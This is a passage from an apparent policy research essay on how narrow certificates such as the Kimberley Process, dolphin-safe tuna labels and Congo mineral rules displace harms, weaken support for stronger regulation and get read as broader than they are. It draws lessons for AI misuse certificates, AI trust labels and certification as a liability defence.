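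Researchers can estimate the missing figure by comparing the diamond trade with a similar trade that has no scheme. They can also run an experiment that randomly selects who hears about a narrow measure. The comparison deals with real politics, but no two trades match closely. An experiment can produce well-matched groups, but it usually measures only survey answers.

A narrow scheme might use up attention, staff and money that would have gone to other harms. Or it might weaken support for stronger rules, because voters and officials feel that somebody has dealt with the problem. Displacement can make other harms grow without either effect, even if everyone cares about them as much as before.

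### Diamonds after 2003

Bieri (2009), in *The Quest for Regulating the Global Diamond Trade*, draws on more than 20 interviews with officials, campaigners and people in the industry to describe what the campaign groups did once the scheme started. Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada each had to commit full-time staff to it. They paid for travel to two general meetings a year and took part in most of the working groups, on subjects such as statistics and rules of procedure. Campaign groups have small budgets, so time spent on export statistics was not available for work on conditions in the mines. This is the most concrete evidence that the scheme used staff time and money that other causes needed. But nobody knows what the same staff would have done otherwise, and donors might not have paid for a campaign about labour.

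The scheme's meetings also led to new work on a harm outside its scope, the poverty of small-scale diggers. Partnership Africa Canada presented a report on the subject at the participants' annual meeting in October 2004. Ian Smillie, who represented the group, told Bieri that they got an hour before lunch, with hardly any time for comments, and "that was more or less the end of it". But over lunch, De Beers proposed a joint conference. The company and the two campaign groups met in London in January 2005 with aid agencies and several governments, and 80 people attended a larger meeting in Ghana that October. These meetings led to the Diamond Development Initiative, which tries to improve conditions for small-scale miners. In one of its first projects, the Initiative studied how Guyana registers its diggers and tracks their output, then used the study for training in Africa.

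The founders of the initiative got to know one another through the Kimberley Process. A few years earlier, the campaigners had been accusing De Beers of buying rebel diamonds, so this partnership would have been unlikely without the scheme. The narrow scheme seems to have helped action on a neglected harm, but the help was small. In 2008, its first year of operation, the initiative had a budget of $287,580. If there were 1.5 million small-scale diamond miners, the figure the World Diamond Council used in 2025, that comes to about 19 cents per miner.

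Press coverage can't show whether the scheme drew attention away from other abuses, because coverage rises and falls for other reasons. The first campaign could point to rebel armies, child soldiers and photographs of people whose hands had been cut off. By 2009, as Bieri points out, campaigners had a more complicated story about governments breaking technical rules. Coverage would probably have fallen when the wars ended, even without a certificate. Events unrelated to conditions in the mines could also raise it again, such as the release of the film *Blood Diamond* in 2006 or a model's testimony at Charles Taylor's trial in 2010.

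Someone who had helped create the scheme made a related point in *Rough Business* (2010), a commentary published by the Institute for Human Rights and Business. The writer thought people might be forgiven for believing, after so much publicity, that the problem was solved. If officials believed this too, they may have paid less attention to Marange. But a general impression is not evidence of what any particular official did, and the participants did hold up Marange's exports.

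The spread of due diligence is a more promising test because it created duties that companies can meet or fail to meet. The OECD issued its guidance for minerals in 2010, and the UN endorsed general principles on business and human rights in 2011. France passed a law in 2017 that requires large companies to look for serious abuses in their supply chains. A German law took effect in 2023, and the EU adopted a directive in 2024 but has since reduced its reach. The Kimberley Process did not stop governments from adopting these broader approaches. Most of the jewellers that Human Rights Watch assessed in 2020 had also improved their practices.

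The EU's mineral regulation omits diamonds, as we would expect if the Kimberley certificate had delayed stricter rules for them, but the omission doesn't show that it did. The regulation also omits rubies and jade, which had no comparable certificate and whose trade has financed armed forces in Myanmar. A simpler explanation is that European officials took their list of minerals from American legislation on the war in Congo. Diamond companies may well have used the certificate as an argument against regulation, though.

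### One story about the war in Congo

The American legislation grew out of a campaign much like the one against conflict diamonds. Armed groups in eastern Congo were taxing or running mines for gold and for tin, tantalum and tungsten, which are used in electronics. Campaigners asked consumers to think about the metal in their phones. In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banking. Its section 1502 requires companies listed in the United States to find out whether these minerals come from Congo or its neighbours and, if so, to investigate and report whether they financed armed groups. It does not ban the minerals. The method is due diligence, but the harm is close to the one the Kimberley Process covers, since the section addresses money for armed groups, not wages or child labour.

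The political scientist Séverine Autesserre argued in *Dangerous Tales* (2012) that such campaigns had reduced a complicated war to a few simple stories. These usually held that the illegal mineral trade was the main cause of the violence, that the rape of women and girls was its main consequence, and that restoring the authority of the state was the solution. Each story had some truth in it, but many of the fights were over land, local political power or the rights of people whom their neighbours regarded as foreigners, and mining rules did little to resolve these disputes. Killings, torture and forced recruitment also got less attention than sexual violence.

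Autesserre thought the simple stories caused harm as well as distracting people. Attention to rape made it a useful bargaining tool for some commanders, attempts to control mining helped some armed groups tighten their hold on the mines, and aid for state authority strengthened officials and soldiers who were abusing people. She based this on years of fieldwork and interviews in Congo, including with the foreign diplomats and aid workers who used the stories, so she is a good witness to how they set priorities. A project that fitted one of the stories was easier to explain to a donor than one that settled local disputes over land.

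Her account describes the mechanism in more detail than any study of diamonds does, but it lacks the same comparison. Congo's war had killed huge numbers of people but had received little attention abroad, and a story about phones may have been the only way to interest an American senator. Without it, the money might have gone to another country rather than to land disputes in Congo. Her evidence is strongest on how officials divided their attention once they had decided to act, and weaker on whether the mineral campaign reduced their total attention to Congo.

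### What the mineral rule did

Researchers have studied the effects of section 1502 more closely, partly because it disrupted the trade abruptly. In September 2010, Congo's president imposed a ban on small-scale mining in the three eastern provinces most affected, which lasted six months. In April 2011, soon after the ban ended, many foreign smelters stopped buying from the region because they could not show where the ore came from. Legal demand for tin, tantalum and tungsten from much of eastern Congo collapsed before the American regulator issued its detailed rules in August 2012.

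In *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), the economists Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim compared districts that had these mines with others, before and after the change. They found that armed groups looted civilians more often after the policy, and that battles moved towards gold mines. The law covered gold as well, but small amounts of gold are valuable and easy to smuggle, and controls had little effect on it. Parker and Vadheim explained the looting with an old idea in economics, that a "stationary bandit" has reasons for restraint. An armed group that taxes a tin mine every week wants the miners to stay and keep digging. Once the mine has no buyers, the group gains nothing from leaving the village alone, so it may rob it and move on.

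Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt extended the analysis over a longer period in *More legislation, more violence?* (2018). They estimated that in a district with an average number of gold mines, the law raised the incidence of battles by 44 percent, looting by 51 percent and riots by 28 percent, compared with the averages before the law. Gold is the trade that armed groups would be expected to turn to. In October 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, similarly found no evidence that the American rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and linked the rule to a spread of violence around small-scale gold mines.

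In 2016 Parker also published a study of infant deaths with Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea. They used mothers' reports of their children's births and deaths in a household survey to compare villages near the affected mines with others. Their most cautious estimate was that deaths rose from about 60 to 146 per 1,000 births, an increase of 143 percent. They thought the most likely cause was that families who had lost their mining income bought less health care. The measure itself harmed the people it was supposed to protect. This isn't displacement, because no armed group had to change its behaviour for it to happen. The finding supports the defenders' worry about what happens to poor miners when buyers face a stricter test.

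Several other things happened at the same time. The president's ban was a separate decision, though American pressure probably influenced it. The M23 rebellion broke out in April 2012 and brought heavy fighting to North Kivu. The average price of gold rose by about 80 percent between 2008 and 2011, which would have made gold mines more attractive to armed groups regardless of the law. Comparing districts helps control for events that affected the whole region equally, but a high gold price affects gold districts most. The estimates are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its exact size.

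Supporters of the law also cite surveys of the mines it was meant to reach. In the middle of the decade, IPIS found that roughly four in five miners of tin, tantalum and tungsten worked at sites without interference from armed groups, and that gold mines were far more exposed. Dirk-Jan Koch and Sara Kinsbergen argued in *Exaggerating unintended effects?* (2018) that critics had overstated the damage. Both sides can be partly right. If armed men moved from the tin mines to the gold mines, surveys of tin mines would show an improvement even if the number of battles across the province did not fall.

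The switch to gold in the Central African Republic suggests that the diamond trade has some of the same features. But in a placebo test, Binzel and colleagues found no general shift of fighting to African gold areas. An armed group can switch from diamonds to gold only if it can reach gold, and the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended before most rebels would have needed to switch.

### Dolphins, sharks and turtles

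The "dolphin-safe" label on tinned tuna is one of the best-known single-harm labels, and observers on fishing boats have recorded what happened outside its scope. In the eastern tropical Pacific, large yellowfin tuna often swim beneath herds of dolphins. From the late 1950s, crews learned to catch the tuna by chasing the dolphins with speedboats and surrounding them with a purse seine, a long net that closes at the bottom. Many dolphins got tangled in the nets and drowned. Boats killed about 133,000 dolphins in 1986.

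In April 1990, after a campaign that included video filmed secretly on a tuna boat, the three largest American canning companies promised to stop buying tuna caught by setting nets around dolphins. A federal law later that year set the conditions for the "dolphin-safe" label. Its main test for the eastern Pacific concerned the fishing method and required that the boat had not set its nets around dolphins on purpose.

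Crews who wanted to sell to American canners had to find tuna another way. They could look for schools swimming alone, or set their nets around logs and other floating objects, where fish gather. More and more boats built their own floating objects and attached radio beacons to them. Few dolphins gather under these objects, but turtles, sharks, young tuna and many other fish do, and the nets catch them all.

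Martín Hall, a biologist at the commission that manages tuna fishing in the region, used observers' records to estimate the trade-off. According to a widely quoted estimate based on such records, for each dolphin spared, fishing around logs kills 27 sharks and rays, 382 mahi-mahi, more than a thousand triggerfish and other small fish, and large numbers of young tuna. It also kills about one sea turtle for every 17 dolphins spared. Some people would accept this trade-off because they value a dolphin more than a shark, but shoppers can't learn about it from the "dolphin-safe" label.

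The number of sharks and rays lost for each dolphin saved depends on how many dolphins die each time a boat sets its net around them. That number fell from roughly a dozen in 1986 to about half a dolphin by 1993, because crews had become much better at letting the animals escape over the edge of the net. The estimate of 27 sharks and rays is based on these later conditions. At the 1986 death rate, the same change of method would have meant losing only about one shark or ray for each dolphin saved. The label's rule on method was therefore much easier to justify when Congress wrote it than a few years later.

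A 1992 agreement among governments in the region brought most of the improvement. It limited how many dolphins each large boat could kill and put an observer on board to count. A captain who reached the limit had to stop setting nets on dolphins for the rest of the year. Deaths fell below 4,000 in 1993, even though boats were still surrounding dolphins thousands of times a year. Under the limit, crews had a reason to fish more carefully rather than to fish somewhere else, which is what a ban on the method had encouraged.

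In 1997 Congress tried to allow the dolphin-safe label on tuna caught by setting nets around dolphins, if the observer saw none killed or seriously injured. Greenpeace and WWF supported the change. Earth Island Institute, the group behind the original campaign, opposed it because repeated chases may exhaust dolphins and separate mothers from their calves, which an observer counting dead dolphins would miss. The change depended on official findings about such effects, and American courts blocked it. The two sides agreed on which harm the label should cover but not on how to test for it, and the choice of test greatly affected sharks and turtles.

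Fishing around floating objects would have grown even without the label. It also spread in other oceans, where tuna rarely swim with dolphins, because beacons made it cheap and canners wanted skipjack, a smaller tuna that gathers under such objects. But the label directly affected boats in the eastern Pacific that had lived by setting nets around dolphins, since the American market had closed to that method and fishing around floating objects was one of the few profitable alternatives.

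### A small measure in place of a large one

Displacement changes what miners and fishing crews do, but a narrow measure may also make voters and officials lose interest in a stronger one. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this in 2019 with six experiments on climate and pension policy. They asked Americans whether they would introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some respondents could also choose a *nudge*, a cheap measure that steers people without forcing them. This one signed households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. Respondents who were offered both measures could support both.

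The table gives the share of people who supported the tax. In the first five rows, the nudge was either unavailable or available. In the other rows, people answered a question about the tax either before or after one about the nudge.

| Experiment | Policy and nudge | Tax alone or first | Nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A (201 people) | Carbon tax, green energy nudge | 70% | 55% |
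| 1B (800 people), costs played down | Carbon tax, green energy nudge | 72% | 63% |
| 1B, costs stressed | Carbon tax, green energy nudge | 46% | 38% |
| 2 (802 people) | Carbon tax, green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| 2 | Carbon tax, pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
| 3A (1,208 people) | Carbon tax, green energy nudge | 61% | 43% |
| 3A | Higher social security tax, pension nudge | 59% | 41% |
| 3B (641 policy graduates) | Carbon tax, green energy nudge | 76% | 59% |
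| 3B | Higher social security tax, pension nudge | 64% | 54% |
| 4 | Carbon tax, green energy nudge | 70% | 60% |

Neither result in experiment 1B is significant at the usual 5 percent level, nor is the pension result in 3B or the comparison in experiment 4. But the results point the same way in every comparison except one, and pooling the climate experiments gives a clear effect. Experts showed the effect too. The participants in 3B had all attended a school of public policy, and just over half had held a job in which they influenced policy.

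The exception matters most for a single-harm certificate. When Hagmann and his colleagues paired the carbon tax with a nudge about pensions, support for the tax did not fall. People gave up the tax only when the easier measure seemed to deal with the same problem, not because they were unwilling to approve two policies or felt they had done enough good for one day.

Whether a certificate against biological misuse would weaken support for rules on AI fraud therefore depends on whether people see the two as separate problems. Someone who does would treat the certificate like the pension nudge and want fraud rules as much as before, but someone who sees both as part of "AI safety" might treat it like the green energy nudge and want them less. Similarly, a minister who sees rebel finance and child labour as separate problems has no reason to neglect one because of a certificate for the other,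 but a minister who sees both as "the diamond problem" might do so. None of the studies described here tested this with AI certificates, though the experiment would be cheap to run.

In experiment 4, telling people that the green energy nudge would make only a small difference to emissions also prevented the effect. Support for the tax was 72 percent among people told this, against 60 percent among those who heard about the nudge alone. Support for the nudge hardly changed. A plain statement of how little a measure does may therefore protect support for stronger rules without reducing support for the measure itself.

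Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, studied a situation closer to the politics of an industry scheme. They told people about companies that had voluntarily agreed to modest limits on environmental damage, then measured their support for government regulation. The participants were voters, environmental activists recruited with the help of the Audubon conservation group, and government officials. In all three groups, the voluntary limits reduced demand for tougher law. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

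That last result bears on certificates because their sponsors usually want everyone to take part. A scheme that covers the whole trade is better at stopping the harm, and it also makes the claim that the trade has put its house in order more believable. The World Diamond Council's warranties and the White House Accord both invite that reaction, since each covers many of the companies that a law would have to regulate. (The Kimberley Process itself is different, because governments run it.)

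Voters are right to want less regulation if a voluntary scheme removes most of the harm. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a legal study that discusses these experiments, notes that self-regulation can sometimes achieve benefits at lower cost, provided that companies make a genuine effort. But Malhotra and colleagues studied relatively modest schemes, and companies have an obvious reason to offer a mild rule if it lets them avoid a strict law.

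Other experiments on climate policy have had different results. Ash Gillis and colleagues reported in *Convincing conservatives* (2021) that news of companies' action could raise support for climate measures among people who distrust government. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber found in *Moderating spillover* (2021) that drawing attention to people's own green behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and could increase it. A small step can persuade people that a problem is real and can be addressed, but it can also persuade them that somebody has already done enough. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the audience and on whether the measure looks like a first step or a substitute for further action.

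All these experiments share a limit: a person who ticks a box against a hypothetical carbon tax gives up nothing, while a legislator who abandons a real bill has heard from lobbyists, colleagues and voters for months. Survey effects of 10 or 15 points may be much smaller under those conditions. They may also persist, since each time a bill comes up, lobbyists can argue again that the industry is already dealing with the problem.

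### Whether talk of AI catastrophe hides nearer harms

In AI policy, the usual complaint is that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that already exist. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States.

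The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in writing style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause each of several dangers, how likely each was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

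People who had read about extinction mostly did not give lower ratings to harms such as bias and job losses. Lower ratings would be expected if concern about catastrophe displaced nearer concerns. In the first experiment, these readers thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The third experiment showed a smaller rise that could have been chance. In every group of that experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

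The exception was the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had set out 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some differences will appear by chance, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the result just missed the usual threshold (P = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher. The plausible range, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so the third experiment gives little support for a drop as large as 0.42.

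This is good evidence against a simple form of the complaint, that reading a few alarming headlines makes people stop caring about bias. But participants could rate every danger nine out of ten, while a minister with 20 inspectors has to divide them among problems. The participants also answered soon after reading the headlines once, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do, or how people would react to an official certificate.

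The forum essay *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. The experiments don't support so general a conclusion. The assumption is plausible for remedies that serve several purposes. A law that makes developers report serious incidents could help officials deal with fraud as well as weapons. The assumption is less plausible for specialised work. A biologist who tests whether a model helps with pathogens can't easily check a hiring tool for discrimination as well, so the agency has to decide which expert to employ.

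The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. That could happen even if public opinion never changed, because officials and funders choose what to study.

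The public and the institutions seem to have come to focus on different harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, write that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, attention to catastrophe can hardly have kept the public from worrying about other harms. Yet American law and the White House Accord concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers, so public concern clearly doesn't determine which harms officials choose to cover.

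Expert opinion doesn't explain the short lists either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three risks that worried them most from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent chose them, followed by concentration of power at 23.5 percent and disinformation at 22.1 percent. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 percent. Experts who want a certificate against weapons would therefore have many colleagues with other priorities, who could compete for the same grants and official posts.

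To test whether action on one harm weakens action on others, researchers would need to track funding and staff. The Commerce Department's change of focus for its AI testing centre in June 2025 may allow a before-and-after comparison. Researchers could count how many tests the centre ran on each subject, who ran them and what happened to the projects that lost priority. They would still have to separate the effect of the narrower scope from that of the change of administration that produced it. An administration that wanted less work on discrimination would probably have cut that work even without a list of weapons risks to replace it.

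### Where the evidence is strongest

Displacement is the best supported of the three effects. In Congo and in the Pacific, researchers recorded both the activity that a rule discouraged and the harm that grew where people moved. They can argue about how much of the change the rule caused, but they recorded actual shark deaths and battles near gold mines, not questionnaire answers. In both cases, people had a profitable alternative close at hand, which not every trade offers. Where people lack one, a narrow rule may cause little displacement.

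The evidence is next strongest for loss of support for stronger rules. Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the small measure changed people's answers, but not that it would stop a real law. The pension result also narrows the danger to cases in which people think the small measure and the stronger rule deal with the same problem. The evidence is weakest for lost attention. The AI experiments found no consistent sign of it among the public, and the claims about institutions rest on accounts such as Autesserre's, which nobody has been able to compare with what would have happened without the dominant story.

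None of the three is firmly established on a large scale for the Kimberley Process. The clearest instance is the move to gold in the Central African Republic, which resulted from an embargo on that country's exports, not from the wording of the certificate. Critics who say the scheme made forced labour or child labour worse are therefore claiming more than anyone has shown. Their claim that it did nothing about those abuses is better supported.

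## Whether people read a narrow certificate as a broad one

IMPACT's charge that diamond certificates create false confidence depends on what people believe about them, but most of the critics' evidence describes conditions in the mines. Jewellers, shoppers or officials could read a certificate as covering more than it does. Jewellers are the easiest to study because outsiders can see how much a company investigates its stones, and a company that thinks someone has already vouched for them has little reason to investigate further.

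### What jewellers did

For Human Rights Watch's *The Hidden Cost of Jewelry* (2018), researchers wrote to 13 jewellery and watch companies. They chose large, well-known firms from different markets, which together made about a tenth of the world's jewellery sales. Ten responded. A 2020 follow-up added Mikimoto of Japan and Chow Tai Fook of Hong Kong, and nine of the 15 responded.

Both times the researchers looked for seven things: a supply chain policy written into contracts, records tracing gold and diamonds to the mine, assessment of human rights risks, action on those risks, outside audits, yearly public reporting and publication of suppliers' names. They relied on the companies' answers and on published documents, so they could not rank a firm that disclosed almost nothing. In Rapaport's *Ethical Dilemma*, a Rolex spokesperson replied that the company's silence did not mean its materials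 were untraceable.

| Ranking | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | None | None |
| Strong | Tiffany | Tiffany, Pandora |
| Moderate | Bulgari, Cartier, Pandora, Signet | Bulgari, Cartier, Signet |
| Fair | (Not used) | Boodles, Chopard, Harry Winston |
| Weak | Boodles, Chopard, Christ, Harry Winston | Chow Tai Fook, Christ, Tanishq |
| Very weak | Tanishq | None |
| Unranked for lack of information | Kalyan, Rolex, TBZ | Kalyan, Mikimoto, Rolex, TBZ |

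Human Rights Watch ranked five companies higher in 2020 than in 2018. Three of them moved from "weak" to "fair", a category the 2018 ranking did not have, so the finer scale may explain part of their rise. But 11 of the 15 companies had taken at least some steps to improve, while the Kimberley Process kept its narrow definition of conflict diamonds. Most of these companies therefore did not take the certificate to mean that they had nothing left to do.

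Some companies used Kimberley compliance as a broader assurance. In June 2018 Human Rights Watch wrote, without giving a number, that many of the 13 companies cited it as evidence that their diamonds were "responsibly sourced", while doing little to look for forced labour. Harry Winston's short reply to the 2018 questions dealt mainly with its Kimberley compliance and its membership of the Responsible Jewellery Council. Mikimoto said on its website that it followed the Kimberley Process and the industry's warranties and that all its diamonds were conflict-free. Human Rights Watch found no other information about how the company checked for abuses.

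A company that cites the certificate in this way may have misread it, or it may know the certificate's limits and expect that its customers don't. Tiffany clearly knew the limits, since it refused to buy diamonds from Zimbabwe or Angola even though both countries could issue valid certificates. Tiffany and Signet had also publicly called the scheme's mandate too narrow.

One way to check whether companies read the Kimberley certificate too broadly is to compare how they treat gold, which has no such certificate. In 2020 four of the 15 companies said they could trace at least some of their gold to the mine, and several others bought recycled gold to avoid the risks of mining. Few could trace any diamonds. In 2018 the German chain Christ bought almost only recycled gold, but for diamonds it required Kimberley compliance and did not trace the stones even to a country.

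We would expect this if the certificate made jewellers less curious about diamonds. However, De Beers and the Russian company Alrosa, which together control about half of rough diamond production, do not tell buyers which mine a stone came from, so a jeweller who buys from them cannot trace the stones even if it wants to. Signet also fits the pattern badly. In 2018 it required diamond suppliers to look for human rights risks, but required only that gold suppliers' metal be conflict-free.

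### Reliance on the Responsible Jewellery Council

The 2018 report shows over-reliance most clearly with the Responsible Jewellery Council, not the Kimberley Process. Cartier waived its own audits for suppliers that held the council's certificate. Signet did much the same if the supplier's council audit also covered Signet's rules. The council's code covers human rights, labour and the environment, so a jeweller who relies on it for those subjects is not reading a narrow certificate as a broad one. The danger is that the checks are too weak. Human Rights Watch found that auditors mainly reviewed documents and visited a sample of facilities, and generally went to a mine only when the mine or its owner was seeking certification.

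The council's certificates can still mislead about scope, because a company may leave out sites it does not control. The mining company Rio Tinto left out the Grasberg gold mine in Indonesia, where many workers had died, because it owned only 40 percent of the mine. A small subsidiary can also join alone, and if its name resembles its parent's, the whole group may benefit from the association. The certificate then covers many harms but few places, and a buyer who sees only the company's name may assume it covers everything the company does.

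The council denied that its standards and governance were flawed. Rapaport also quotes retailers who welcomed the report as a warning and others who thought Human Rights Watch expected too much progress too quickly.

### Fair wages and calories

The *halo effect* is the tendency to assume that something with one good quality has others. Schuldt, Muller and Schwarz (2012), in *The "Fair Trade" Effect*, tested whether people who hear that a chocolate company treats its workers well also think its chocolate has fewer calories. How a company treats its workers doesn't affect calories, so any difference would mean that people were reading too much into the claim.

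ConfectioneryNews' *Ethical claims create health halos, study suggests* (2012) describes two small experiments, one with 56 people surveyed online and the other with 192 students. In the first, according to DeGroat's *Consumers mistake fair-trade foods for lower-calorie* (2012), some people read that a company paid cocoa farmers 50 percent more than the market price, while others read that the farmers got less than a fair price. People judged the fair trade chocolate to be lower in calories. In the second, students read that a company's suppliers gave their workers excellent wages and health care, that they did the opposite, or nothing on the subject. Only students with strong ethical views about food judged the chocolate to be lower in calories when the workers were treated well than when they were treated badly.

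The comparison with a bad employer makes these results harder to apply to a shop, where people usually choose between a chocolate bar with a fair trade label and one with no label. Part of the difference may come from people thinking worse of the bad company's chocolate, a negative halo that Schuldt pointed out.

A 2010 experiment at the University of Michigan avoided that problem by comparing ordinary Oreo cookies with Oreos "made with organic flour and sugar". All 114 students saw a nutrition label giving 160 calories for two cookies, then rated the calories compared with other brands from 1 (fewer) to 7 (more). The average was 5.17 for the ordinary cookies and 3.94 for the organic ones. Because the question asked about other brands, students could give different answers without disbelieving the label, but the organic description still lowered the ratings even though students had seen the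 correct number.

Later results are less consistent. Besson, Durand and Zerhouni (2025), in *The Organic Halo Effect*, asked 198 people about 20 foods and found that an organic label lowered calorie estimates only for the high-calorie ones. The review *Does sustainability marketing make people think food is healthier?* found 13 tests of whether sustainability claims changed beliefs about specific nutritional qualities. Four showed the expected halo, four showed no significant effect, three showed a partial halo and two showed the opposite. In one of the tests with no significant effect, 150 Italian shoppers compared packets of cookies that were identical except for a "sustainable agriculture" label on one, and saw no difference in nutrition. The review found that such claims had more consistent effects on general impressions of healthiness.

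A good reputation can also count against a product. The New Republic's *Just Because You Bought Your Granola Bar at Whole Foods* describes an experiment in which people rated the taste of a granola bar from a charitable company at 4.12 out of 7 and one from a selfish company at 5.04. They apparently assumed that the charitable company's bar was healthier and that healthier food tastes worse.

*The 'healthy = sustainable' heuristic* (Eichin, Effert and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a certificate. Adults in Austria saw pictures of foods with an invented score for either health or sustainability. The researchers gave the same food a high score for some people and a low score for others, then asked about the quality that the score did not cover. High health scores made foods seem more sustainable, by 0.39 standard deviations, and high sustainability scores made them seem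 healthier, by 0.22. Both effects are small by the usual convention. The researchers excluded 1,455 people for failing attention checks, leaving 712, so the results probably leave out careless shoppers, who might rely most on a quick impression.

Shoppers therefore do read too much into labels, but the effect is modest and varies with the product, the shopper and the quality they infer. Experiments on food probably understate the risk for diamonds in one respect. Rebel finance and forced labour are both ways a mine can harm people, so inferring "no forced labour" from "no rebels" is much easier than inferring low calories from fair wages.

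### What buyers make of "conflict-free"

Shoppers see the seller's phrase "conflict-free" instead of a Kimberley certificate, and surveys are more about whether they care than about what they think the phrase means. In a 2016 survey of 75,000 people that Human Rights Watch cites, 36 percent of millennials and 27 percent of older single people said responsible sourcing was the feature of a diamond ring they were least likely to compromise on. A diamond buyer for an Oregon jeweller told Rapaport that perhaps 10 percent of customers cared, and the head of the trade body Jewelers of America said he had no sense of how many asked. It would be useful to ask shoppers whether a conflict-free diamond can come from a mine where soldiers force people to dig, which the Kimberley definition allows.

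American judges have disagreed about how people understand "conflict free". The law on minerals from Congo defined "DRC conflict free" narrowly, by whether the minerals had financed or benefited armed groups. In April 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not make companies declare that their products had "not been found" to be "DRC conflict free". The majority called the label "a metaphor that conveys moral responsibility for the Congo war". When the court reconsidered the case in 2015, Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, partly because the law defined the term and companies could explain it. Neither side had survey evidence, but if the majority was right that people take failing the test as a general moral verdict, they probably take passing it as one too.

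Advertising rules deal with this kind of over-reading mainly in environmental claims. The US Federal Trade Commission's jewellery guides explain how to use words such as "gold" and "flawless", but they do not define "conflict-free", so only the general ban on deceptive claims applies to that term. In its 2012 Green Guides, the commission warns that an environmental seal is likely to suggest general benefits if it does not give the basis for the certification, and it advises sellers to add clear wording that limits the claim.

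Since 27 September 2026, EU law has banned environmental claims about a whole product when they are true of only one aspect of it. This is close to a rule against presenting a narrow certificate as a broad one, but it does not apply to claims about war or labour. The same law requires labels about social qualities to rest on a certification scheme or come from a public authority, but a label could meet that condition and still cover only one harm.

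### Trust labels on AI

Researchers first studied whether AI labels make people trust a system at all. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland about a label from a Swiss foundation. The label increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy but found it less convincing about how well a model performed, which suggests they read labels with some care. But the label covered several qualities at once, so the survey could not show whether a certificate for one quality raises trust in another.

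Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues got a weaker result in *In Seal We Trust?* (2024). Seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but trust rose among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. A misuse certificate from a respected government institute might therefore be more persuasive than one from an unknown firm, and people might also be more likely to read it too broadly.

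A 2025 experiment by Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues comes closer to testing over-reading. They showed more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe social media posts with pictures, some of them labeled as AI-made. The labels described only the origin of the pictures, yet people believed true claims less when the picture beside them had an AI label. They also found false claims with human-made pictures more believable when other posts had labels, as if a missing label meant that the claim was true. If people treat a misuse certificate the same way, they might assume that fraud is not a problem because the certificate doesn't mention it.

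Website privacy seals show how such a mistake could harm people. TRUSTe, a company, certified sites that met its privacy standards. Benjamin Edelman compared certified sites with others, using a security firm's tests for spam, malicious downloads and similar problems. He found that 5.4 percent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest, so a visitor who took the seal as a sign of general honesty would have done worse than one who ignored it. The reason may be that dubious sites had more to gain from a seal.

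### Certificates as a legal defence

Reading a narrow certificate as a broad one matters more when officials do it than when shoppers do, because officials can write that reading into law. Human Rights Watch opposed legal exemptions for members of industry schemes, arguing that voluntary schemes often miss abuses and offer victims no remedy.

Officials have not always treated a Kimberley certificate as proof of good conduct. In October 2019 American customs officers began detaining rough diamonds from small-scale mining at Marange because of evidence of forced labour. The EU banned Russian diamonds from January 2024 despite their certificates. In both cases governments used separate laws against harms the certificate does not cover, though the American order came 11 years after the army took over the Marange fields.

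Legislators can limit what a certificate proves, as the EU has done with timber. Under a 2010 regulation, timber with a licence from an approved exporting country counted as legally harvested, which was all the regulation required. The EU's 2023 deforestation regulation added a second requirement, that production had not destroyed forest. It accepts the licence as proof of legality but not as proof that the second requirement is met. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a cybersecurity certificate counts only towards the Act's cybersecurity requirements, and only as far as the certificate covers them. A company cannot use it to show that its system does not discriminate.

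The EU's 2024 directive on due diligence, as first adopted, also allowed companies to be held liable for harm even if they had joined an industry scheme or used outside verification. Some American proposals on AI would instead have let certification limit liability. The original version of SB 813, a California bill of 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. If such a certificate dealt mainly with weapons and cyberattacks, it could protect the developer against a claim about an injury that nobody had tested for. People harmed in that way would lose a remedy even if every buyer understood what the certificate covered.

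### Printing the limits on the label

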